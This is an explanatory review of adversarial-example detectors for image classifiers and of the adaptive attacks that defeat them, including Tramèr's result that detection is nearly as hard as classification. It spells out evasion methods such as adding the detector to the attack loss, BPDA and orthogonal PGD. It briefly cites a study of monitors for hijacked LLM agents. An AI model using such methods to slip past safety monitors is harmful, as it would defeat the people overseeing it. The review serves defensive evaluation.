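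One of the detectors had 99.99 per cent accuracy on its test set, yet the solver found undetected adversarial examples near every natural image that Joosse tried. The permitted change was only about half a grey level in an ordinary image file. Detectors with higher test accuracy had more undetected adversarial examples near the images, which Joosse attributes to detectors fitting the particular attack that produced the test set. The solver handles linear conditions and cannot represent an RBF kernel exactly, so Joosse's version of SafetyNet was probably simpler than the original. The result is therefore stronger evidence against judging detectors by their test accuracy than against SafetyNet itself.

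As of 2026, no one other than SafetyNet's designers appears to have published an attack on it using CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The designers' figures come from attacks that smoothed the detector crudely and seem to have ignored the confidence rule.

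## Do other detectors that read internal activations hold up?

SafetyNet was one of many detectors that researchers proposed within about a year. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They did not test SafetyNet, but two of the ten resemble it. One applies support vector machines to a classifier's inner layers, and the other uses a Gaussian kernel to compare an image's activations with stored ones.

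Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers. The first attacks only the classifier, unaware of the detector. The second has white-box access to both. The third knows how the designers trained the detector, but has to train a copy on different data. Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. All ten failed against the second. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two added some only on simple datasets.

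### Adding the detector to the loss

To attack a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N,\\ \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1.\end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F$ gives the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and $Z_D$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest class logit is 9, the extra class scores 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 and wins when $Z_D$ is 0.5, but scores 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and loses when $Z_D$ is −0.5. An image that $G$ assigns to a wrong ordinary class has therefore been misclassified and has passed the detector, so the attacker can run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$. They chose this form because $G$ is mostly linear. If the loss varied by several orders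 of magnitude, no single constant $c$ could balance it against the size of the change.

They used this attack on Metzen and colleagues' detector subnetwork, which reads the classifier's inner layers. The best subnetwork they could train caught 81 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner images made to fool the classifier alone, but it also rejected 28 per cent of natural images. The attack on $G$ evaded it completely. Evading the detector raised the average L2 change on CIFAR-10 by 34 per cent, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the change was still invisible. An attacker with only a copy of the detector could make images that evaded the original 84 per cent of the time, or 98 per cent with a larger change.

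Li and Li's detector reduces the activations at each convolutional layer to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. A linear support vector machine at each layer then classifies the image as natural or adversarial, and the system accepts the image only if every machine classifies it as natural. On ImageNet, the first machine caught 80 per cent of images from an older attack with no false rejections. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the first machine caught 56 per cent and rejected 40 per cent of natural images. False rejections accumulate because any layer can reject an image. Five independent machines that each reject 40 per cent of natural images, for example, would together reject 92 per cent. Li and Li's full system rejected 98 per cent of natural images on CIFAR-10, which made it unusable even without an attack designed to evade it.

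The third detector, by Feinman and colleagues, is the closest to SafetyNet. It measures how near an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the same label:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $h$ gives the activations, $X_t$ is the set of training images with the label $t$ that the classifier chose, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The detector rejects an image if this density is too low. On CIFAR-10 the idea failed without an adaptive attack, because 80 per cent of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

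On MNIST the detector did catch ordinary attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a second term to the loss:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0)\big).$$

Carlini and Wagner set $m$ to the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ on the training images, so the term is zero once the adversarial image is at least as typical as half of those images. The attack first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the result until it passed the detector. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough that a person might notice it. This is a real gain in robustness, but only on MNIST. They describe an SVM with an RBF kernel, the kind SafetyNet uses, as essentially identical to this density estimate.

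### A badly chosen loss

Feinman and colleagues also proposed a detector that runs the classifier many times with dropout, which switches off units at random, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner put this variation into $G$, the detector still caught 60 per cent of the adversarial images. The variation depends on probabilities, not logits, and no value of $c$ worked well.

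Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random patterns of switched-off units, each giving an ordinary network, and attacked the sum of those networks' losses. If all of them give an image the same wrong label, the original network's answers hardly vary when its units are switched off at random. This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, so the first attempt had made the defence look much stronger than it was. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

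Their advice to designers follows from these tests:

- Use the strongest known attacks, with FGSM as a first check at most.
- Write a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, and run a strong iterative attack on it.
- Report the detection rate together with the false-rejection rate, ideally at 1 per cent false rejections.
- Test on more than MNIST.
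- Release the code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not, even when Carlini and Wagner asked.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a statistic that looks at how an image's neighbours are spread out, since two images can have equally dense surroundings with a different structure. The volume of a ball in $m$ dimensions grows in proportion to $r^m$, where $r$ is its radius. The rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance therefore gives an estimate of the local dimension. From the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to an image's $k$ nearest neighbours, the estimate is

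$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7 for an image with four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It is about 10.5 if they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, because most of a ball's volume is near its surface in a high-dimensional space, so neighbours tend to be almost as far away as the farthest one. Ma and colleagues expected natural images to lie on low-dimensional surfaces and adversarial images just off them. The neighbours of an adversarial image would then come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions.

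Their detector compares each image with a batch of 100 natural ones by measuring the distances between their activations at every layer. This gives one LID value per layer, 26 for their CIFAR-10 network. A logistic regression, trained on natural, randomly noisy and adversarial images, uses these values to decide whether the image is adversarial. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve was 0.989, compared with 0.938 for Feinman and colleagues' two statistics combined. The LID detector scored only 0.824 against FGSM. A detector trained on FGSM images alone still reached 0.933 against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

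Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which added the LID of one late layer to the Carlini-Wagner loss. The attack failed on 95.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and every MNIST image when the detector used only that layer, and on all images when the detector used every layer. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder. But the attack's failure against the full detector is weak evidence, because its loss had no term for the other layers.

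The failures against the single-layer detector had a different cause. The attack could change the image by any amount, so it should always have succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of neighbours. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours, but as the image moves, other images become its nearest neighbours. The gradient for the old set is then unreliable, and the search gets stuck.

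The high-confidence images with which Athalye and colleagues beat this detector avoid the LID term altogether. Within a bound of 0.015, half the usual one, they left the classifier with 2 per cent accuracy, and the detector accepted 97 per cent of the adversarial images. It accepted 98 per cent of natural images, so it could hardly tell the two apart. (The 5 per cent in their summary table is for the usual bound, where accuracy should be lower, not higher, but neither figure suggests useful protection.)

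This is probably because low-confidence adversarial images lie near a class boundary, where neighbours are mixed, while a stronger attack places the activations among those of the wrong class. SafetyNet's designers had found the opposite, that more confident attacks were easier to catch, so a confidence setting that suits one detector may not suit another. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), who are not the SafetyNet team, also found that LID was ineffective on adversarial images made using a different network, which an attacker can produce without access to the defended model.

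Ma and colleagues presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples and left detection at different confidence levels to future work. Athalye and colleagues' result is as damaging to the study of adversarial examples as it is to detection, because if adversarial images can have ordinary LID values, a high value may be a by-product of certain attacks.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced neighbours with a simpler model of normal activations. They treated the activations of each class as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around the class average $\hat\mu_c$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score for an image is

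$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big),$$

where $f(x)$ gives the activations. This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a low score is suspicious. The distance takes normal variation into account. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 within a class, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance on the first feature and 25 on the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance would treat both deviations the same.

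The full method computes a score at each layer:

1. Find the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises its score, $\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x M(x))$. Lee and colleagues found that this can separate normal from abnormal images more clearly.
3. Compute the score again on the changed image.
4. Add up the layers' scores, using weights from a logistic regression.

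On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with 5 per cent of natural images rejected, Lee and colleagues' detector caught 95.8 per cent of Carlini-Wagner images, compared with 82.9 per cent for LID. A version of it tuned only on FGSM images could also detect DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and an iterative form of FGSM. But all four attacks aim only at the classifier, so these figures don't measure resistance to an attacker who knows about the detector.

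Such an attacker would find it easier to get started than with LID or SafetyNet, because the score is a smooth function of the activations as long as the nearest class stays the same, and the detector itself uses the score's gradient in step 2. An attacker can take the same kind of step to make an adversarial image look more normal, while another term in the loss keeps the label wrong. The sign function in step 2 has no useful gradient, but BPDA can replace it on the backward pass. This doesn't prove that the attack would succeed within a small bound, but it makes the missing test easy to run. The distance is still in use, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies it to prompts for language models.

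### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) checks whether the training data support the network's answer at every layer. It finds the training images whose activations are closest to the new image's and looks at their labels. For a candidate label $j$, it counts the neighbours that disagree:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{l} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_l(x) : y_i \ne j \,\}\big|,$$

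where $\Omega_l(x)$ is the set of nearest neighbours at layer $l$. The method then compares this count with the counts for a separate set of natural images under their correct labels. With three layers and ten neighbours at each, suppose 24 of the 30 neighbours are cats. The count for "cat" is 6. If 12 per cent of the comparison images have a count of 6 or more, "cat" gets a credibility of 0.12. The method answers with the most credible label and can reject the image if even that label has little support.

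An attacker faces the same difficulty as with LID, because the neighbours change as the attacker alters the image. The attacker can get around this by choosing training images from another class and pulling the image's activations towards theirs. Sabour and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that small changes to the pixels could do this. The detector also requires the neighbours to agree at several layers, which should make the attack harder, but how much harder needs to be tested.

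### RAILS and the immune system

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks (Immuno-Net)*, extended deep k-nearest neighbours with a method modelled on the immune system. When a pathogen enters the body, B-cells that bind to it multiply and mutate, and those that bind best survive to produce antibodies. The Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System (RAILS) treats the test image as the pathogen and training images as B-cells. It has five stages:

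1. **Sensing:** Check whether the image looks like an outlier. This gives a confidence score but does not affect the answer.
2. **Flocking:** At each chosen layer, find the $k$ nearest training images from every class, so that all classes start equally.
3. **Expansion:** Copy these images with random changes until there are $T$ of them.
4. **Optimisation:** Repeatedly choose pairs of parents with the same label, mix their pixels and add more random changes. Each offspring keeps its parents' label.
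5. **Consensus:** Take the 5 per cent of the final population closest to the test image and let them vote on its label.

The system measures affinity, the equivalent of binding strength, as the negative distance between activations, $A(x_i, x) = -\|f_l(x_i) - f_l(x)\|_2$. It chooses parents with probability

$$P(x_i) = \frac{\exp\big(A(x_i, x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(A(x_j, x)/\tau\big)}.$$

A low temperature $\tau$ strongly favours the closest images. With $\tau = 1$, an image at distance 1 is about seven times ($e^2$) as likely to become a parent as one at distance 3. RAILS can also store the closest 25 per cent as a "memory" for later attacks, but Wang and colleagues did not use the memory in their tests.

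The table compares RAILS with deep k-nearest neighbours and an undefended convolutional network. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives accuracy on natural images, followed by accuracy under attack.

| Data and bound | Undefended network | Deep k-nearest neighbours | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60 levels | 99.16 / 1.01 | 97.99 / 71.05 | 97.95 / 76.67 |
| SVHN, 8 levels | 94.55 / 1.66 | 93.18 / 35.7 | 90.62 / 48.26 |
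| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 87.26 / 32.57 | 86.63 / 41.69 | 82 / 52.01 |

RAILS's largest gain over deep k-nearest neighbours is about 12.5 points, on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on natural images is 4.6 points lower than that of deep k-nearest neighbours, although Wang and colleagues say that accuracy on natural images does not fall appreciably.

The RAILS paper used only PGD attacks and doesn't specify whether they targeted RAILS or the underlying network. RAILS changes images at random, selects parents at random and decides by a vote, so ordinary PGD can't get a useful gradient through the whole system. A fair test would average over the randomness with EoT and pull the test image's activations towards those of another class.

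The CIFAR-10 result also suggests that PGD was weak. The undefended network kept 32.57 per cent accuracy at a bound of 8 levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced a network with thermometer encoding to 1 per cent at about half that bound, which they considered no measurable improvement over a standard model. If the attack couldn't defeat an unprotected network, RAILS's 52.01 per cent accuracy is little evidence of robustness. Wang and colleagues also show that affinity in RAILS rises over time much as it does for B-cells in their laboratory. This supports the biological analogy but has no bearing on whether an attacker can fool the system.

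### Rejection at several layers

Neural Reject, by Melis and colleagues, attaches an SVM with an RBF kernel to the classifier's last hidden layer. The SVM learns the ordinary classes and rejects an image if no class scores highly enough, whereas SafetyNet's SVM learns to separate natural from adversarial examples. Neural Reject therefore needs no adversarial examples for training, and it can reject activations because they are far from anything in the training set. Deep Neural Reject, by Sotgiu and colleagues, applies the same idea to several layers and uses another SVM to combine their scores.

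These detectors are slow because they compare each image with thousands of stored examples. Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, replaced the SVMs with small RBF networks that compute

$$s(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z - z_i\|^2}{\gamma_i}\right) + b,$$

where $z$ is the image's activations at a layer and each $z_i$ is a prototype. In an SVM, the prototypes are training examples and share one kernel width. Training an RBF network also adjusts the position of each prototype and its width $\gamma_i$, so a few prototypes can do the work of many. The single-layer detector went from 736 prototypes to 10 on MNIST, and from more than 5,200 to 100 on CIFAR-10, with almost the same accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the detector with several layers went from 25,555 to roughly 1,000, and its accuracy fell from 91.3 to 89.2 per cent.

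Crecchi and colleagues tested the detectors with an adaptive attack. Within a fixed L2 bound, it minimises

$$\Omega(x') = s_y(x') - \max_{j \notin \{0,\,y\}} s_j(x'),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and class 0 means rejection. Leaving class 0 out of the maximum makes the attack raise the score of a real but wrong class, so it doesn't waste effort on images that the detector will reject. At each step, the attack tries a range of step sizes, each double the last, and keeps the best one. The larger steps help it escape places where the search would otherwise stop.

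The attack still got stuck in Deep Neural Reject's rejection regions, where the kernels' slopes are close to zero. Crecchi and colleagues therefore took the gradient from a copy of the detector with wider kernels, much as SafetyNet's designers had done. They also measured accuracy as they raised the bound on the perturbation size, and note that accuracy should reach zero when the bound is large enough.

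Every detector lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended network. An adversarial image counted as handled correctly if the system either rejected it or gave the right label, and the threshold was set to reject 10 per cent of natural images. For very small changes, accuracy under attack even rose, because the altered images fell into empty regions and the detector rejected them. Larger changes moved the images in among those of another class, where the detector could no longer tell them apart. Testing only the smallest change that fools the classifier would have produced mostly images in the empty regions and made the detectors look stronger.

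FADER was tested better than RAILS, but Crecchi and colleagues claim less for it. They show that a detector with far fewer prototypes is about as robust as the original detectors, and they list better performance under attack as future work. They used their own attack and published accuracy under attack only as graphs.

### Why a useful statistic can stop working

A detector trained on known attacks learns what those attacks happen to produce, which is only a small sample of all the images that would fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner found a clear case in a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that used the pixels of MNIST digits. Adversarial digits differed strongly from natural ones in their last principal components, the directions in which natural digits hardly vary. This happened because ordinary attacks slightly alter the border of the picture, which is almost always black in MNIST.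 An attacker can leave the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

Even when a statistic has a real connection to misclassification, avoiding it may cost the attacker little. Suppose the classifier's score and the detector's score both change linearly with the pixels, along directions $w$ and $v$ of length 1. To fool the classifier, the attacker needs a change $\delta$ with $w^\top\delta = a$. The shortest such change is $a\,w$, which has length $a$. It also moves the detector's score by $a\rho$, where $\rho = w^\top v$ measures how closely the two directions align. An attacker who wants to leave the detector's score unchanged can use

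$$\delta = \frac{a\,(w - \rho\, v)}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the ordinary attack would produce a clear signal in the detector, but the attacker can remove it with a change only 15 per cent longer. At $\rho = 0.9$, the change has to be 2.3 times as long. The 34 per cent increase that Carlini and Wagner measured against the subnetwork would correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.67. More statistics give the attacker more conditions to meet, but the LID detector used 26 statistics, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values to adjust.

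Real networks are not linear, so the attacker has to recompute the classifier's and detector's gradients as the image changes. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack that does this. The attack removes the part of one gradient that lies along the other, so that small steps against the detector do not undo progress against the classifier.

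## Is rejecting an adversarial input easier than classifying it?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, leaving computing time aside, a reject option at most doubles the size of the change that a system can withstand. Many designers of detectors have assumed that rejection is easier than classification. It looks easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, and the system can then decline to answer, while a classifier has to recover the true label from the altered image.

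### Robust error with a reject option

Comparing the two tasks requires a measure of error that applies to both. For an ordinary classifier, this is robust error, which is 100 per cent minus robust accuracy. For a system $f$ that may also return a rejection, written $\bot$, Tramèr defines it as

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{f(x)\ne y \ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}\Big],$$

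where $d$ is the distance between two images and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds. The system fails on an image if it mislabels or rejects the unaltered version, or if it accepts any altered version within the bound and gives it a wrong label. Rejecting an altered version is never a failure.

Suppose a system mislabels 5 of 100 unaltered images and rejects another 7. For 20 of the remaining 88, an attacker can find a change that makes the system accept the image with a wrong label. The robust error is then 32 per cent. A system that rejects everything has a robust error of 100 per cent, because rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error.

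### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's theorem starts with a system that has robust error $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$ when it may reject. From it, he builds a classifier that always gives a label and has robust error of at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat x$, this classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
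2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, choose a label at random.

To see why this works, take a natural image $x$ on which the original system does not fail. An attacker moves it to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within range and the system accepts it. The search may return some other image $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far $x'$ can be from $x$:

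$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The system gives the correct label to every image it accepts within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is correct too. The new classifier therefore succeeds wherever the original system did.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that a natural image of a cat is at (0, 0) and $\varepsilon = 1$. The system labels the cat correctly, and either labels every other point within distance 1 "cat" or rejects it. An attacker submits (0.3, 0.4), which is 0.5 from the cat, and the system rejects it. The classifier then searches the disc of radius 0.5 around that point. The point in the disc furthest from the cat is (0.6, 0.8), at distance 1, so any accepted point the classifier finds has the label "cat". If the attacker had submitted (0.7, 0) instead, the disc would reach (1.2, 0), which the system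 might label "dog". The cat would also be outside the disc, so the search might find no accepted point.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. If a sender writes each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits but can correct only one. A receiver who gets 001 knows it is wrong and can change it to the nearest valid word, 000, but this is right only if one bit flipped.

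Conversely, a classifier with robust error $\beta$ at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a system with a reject option and robust error of at most $\beta$ at $\varepsilon$. The system rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the system accepted an image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of a natural image, but gave it the wrong label. The point halfway between the two images would have the same wrong label and lie within $\varepsilon/2$ of the natural image, so the classifier was not robust there. This construction reduces accuracy on natural images, because the system rejects any that lie close to a class boundary.

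### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run. For CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it has to search changes of up to 4/255, so each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels, which allows about $10^{2931}$ images. Following gradients might find an accepted image quickly, but this isn't guaranteed with a neural network. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector on tasks where no fast classifier is equally robust.

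Robust error also counts every adversarial example, including any that no attacker could find in practice. SafetyNet's designers relied on the difficulty of finding them. If finding them were infeasible, a detector could have a high robust error and still be secure, and the theorem would have no bearing on its security. Hashemi and colleagues' attack suggests that attackers can find adversarial examples for SafetyNet.

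The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, a small region that the attacker may repaint, violates it because two small patches in opposite corners combine into a change that only a large patch could cover.

Tramèr argues that even the impractical classifier would be a surprising discovery. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by lack of data than by lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help, so this part of his case is a judgement about the state of the field.

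### Checking the claims of published detectors

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a detector's reported robust accuracy is plausible. If the detector reaches that accuracy at $\varepsilon$, then a classifier without rejection, though an impractical one, could reach the same accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$, which can be compared with the accuracy of the best real classifiers. For example, 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with rejection implies that 90 per cent is possible at 4/255 without it. In 2021 the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent at 4/255.

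Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors, not including SafetyNet. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Where the designers gave only error rates, he added the false-rejection rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary classification error. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these were 20, 19 and 5 per cent, leaving a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent. The sum may count some images twice, so the implied accuracy could be higher. The table shows six of the 12, including a detector by Miller and colleagues that Tramèr discusses in detail.

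| Detector | Data and bound ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, 4.2 L2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2.7 L2 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2.9 L2 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 4.0 L2 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, 20/255 L-infinity | at least 81% | 59% |
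| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 L-infinity | at least 76% | 30% |

The gaps vary widely. Feinman and colleagues' figure is only 7 points above the best classifier's, and another detector's is 7 per cent against 5, which would not be a breakthrough. Most of the designers also tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats the results as estimates of the worst case. Some of them might answer that they never claimed to withstand every attack, but then their detection rates don't show how secure their detectors are.

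Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, so their results show what the test can add. They also reported strong detection on MNIST for L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could tell from a natural image, so their attack must have missed many successful changes.

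Certified defences, whose designers prove a minimum accuracy mathematically, can be used to check the theorem's factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39 per cent at a bound of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 per cent at 8/255. When the bounds were doubled, the classifier reached 33 per cent at 8/255 and the detector reached 32 per cent at 16/255.

### Classifiers trained to abstain

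Later researchers have mostly refined the theorem, and none appears to have published a rebuttal. One refinement concerns the penalty for rejection. *ATRO* (2020), an early method for adversarial training with a reject option, set a fixed penalty between 0 and ½ for each rejection and a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With no penalty the system could reject everything, and at ½ or more it would have no reason to reject, since guessing between two classes is wrong only half the time.

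Tramèr's definition does not count rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this can hide a serious weakness. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on adversarial images. On MNIST with an L-infinity bound of 0.4, it had 75.5 per cent robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition and rejected only 1.82 per cent of natural images. But changes of 0.02 or less could make it reject 99.3 per cent of the test images.

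Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as a failure if the change is smaller than a share $\alpha$ of the bound. For two classes, their theorem implies that a classifier robust within

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

is enough to build a system with a reject option that is robust within $\varepsilon$ by this stricter definition. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's half. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the classifier has to be robust within three quarters of the bound, and at $\alpha = 1$ rejection gives no advantage.

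They also built a practical version of the detector in Tramèr's reverse theorem. It runs PGD within a small radius of each incoming image and rejects the image if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 they chose a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4 grey levels, so that the system would reject about 5 per cent of the natural images it labels correctly. In theory, the radius should be four levels at a bound of 8/255, but the system would then reject more natural images.

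Chen and colleagues attacked this system with BPDA, looking for images that keep the same wrong label after the PGD step. They also used adaptive attacks against the other methods.

| Method on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust error, rejecting altered images is free | Robust error, rejecting changes up to 0.4 levels also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejects low confidence | 50.0% | 50.1% |
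| CCAT | 72.3% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues' best version | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The detector did about 7 points better than a network that rejects uncertain answers, and the improvement remained when very small changes were counted. But the base classifier already had adversarial training, so the detector added to its existing robustness.

### Defenders with more information

Tramèr's theorem covers a system that is fixed before the attack. In *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images, including the altered ones, before choosing a model. In theory, adding rejection to this setting allows the defender to tolerate changes three times as large. The guarantee holds only if the learning procedure finds a suitable model, which it may not. A practical version reached 73.9 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at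 8/255, compared with 66.6 per cent for the best ordinary classifier the paper cites. That classifier could neither reject images nor see the test batch, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of rejection.

An earlier algorithm, Rejectron, also uses the test batch, and its guarantee covers arbitrary inputs, however large the perturbation. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), each round needs only one run of a standard learning procedure, so if that procedure is fast, Rejectron avoids the infeasible search in Tramèr's proof. But Palumbo and colleagues report that Rejectron performed poorly with deep networks under an attack designed against defences that use the test batch.

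Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved a related equivalence that requires no perturbation bound or infeasible search. They compare detection, which flags inputs on which a published model is wrong, with mitigation, in which the defender either gives its own correct answer or flags the input. A mitigator can serve as a detector because any disagreement between its label and the model's means one of them is wrong. Since a mitigator may flag inputs, the result does not turn a detector into a classifier that always answers. The equivalence also depends on each input having only one correct label. In tasks with many correct outputs, such as generating text, two good answers can differ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task on which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

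### False alarms when attacks are rare

All these definitions measure the worst an attacker could do to each image. In use, attacks may be rare, and most rejected images may then be harmless even if the detector is accurate. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, and the detector catches a share $t$ of these and rejects a share $r$ of natural inputs, the proportion of rejected inputs that are really adversarial is

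$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)\,r}.$$

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), which describes a detector that compares a network's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it, sets the threshold so that $r$ is at most 5 per cent. SafetyNet's confidence rule alone rejects more than that. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and rejects 5 per cent of natural images. It stops 90 attacks and rejects 49,995 harmless images, or about 556 for each attack. The same detector looks excellent on a test set that is half adversarial:

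| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.18% |

At the lowest rate, half of the rejections would be correct only if the detector rejected no more than about one natural image in 11,000. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers in that field still have no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

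Rejecting every image such a detector flags is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 556 times as much harm as a needless rejection, assuming the classifier would have labelled the harmless images correctly. That may be true for a bank that can ask a customer to photograph a cheque again, but it is unlikely for a car that has to brake.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the same effect on detectors meant to spot when an attacker has taken control of a language-model agent. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80 per cent of attacks, and with attacks making up 2 per cent of cases, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision was 11.7 per cent when the harmless cases were all ordinary, but 3.9 per cent when they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

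## Is biological vision itself robust?

Defences modelled on the brain are based on the assumption that brains resist the perturbations that fool networks. This could mean that perturbations made for a network do not fool people, which experiments mostly support for ordinary networks. It could also mean that individual neurons respond stably to small changes, which experiments count against. A third possible meaning is that no small perturbation fools people, but nobody can yet test this properly because researchers do not have the brain's gradients.

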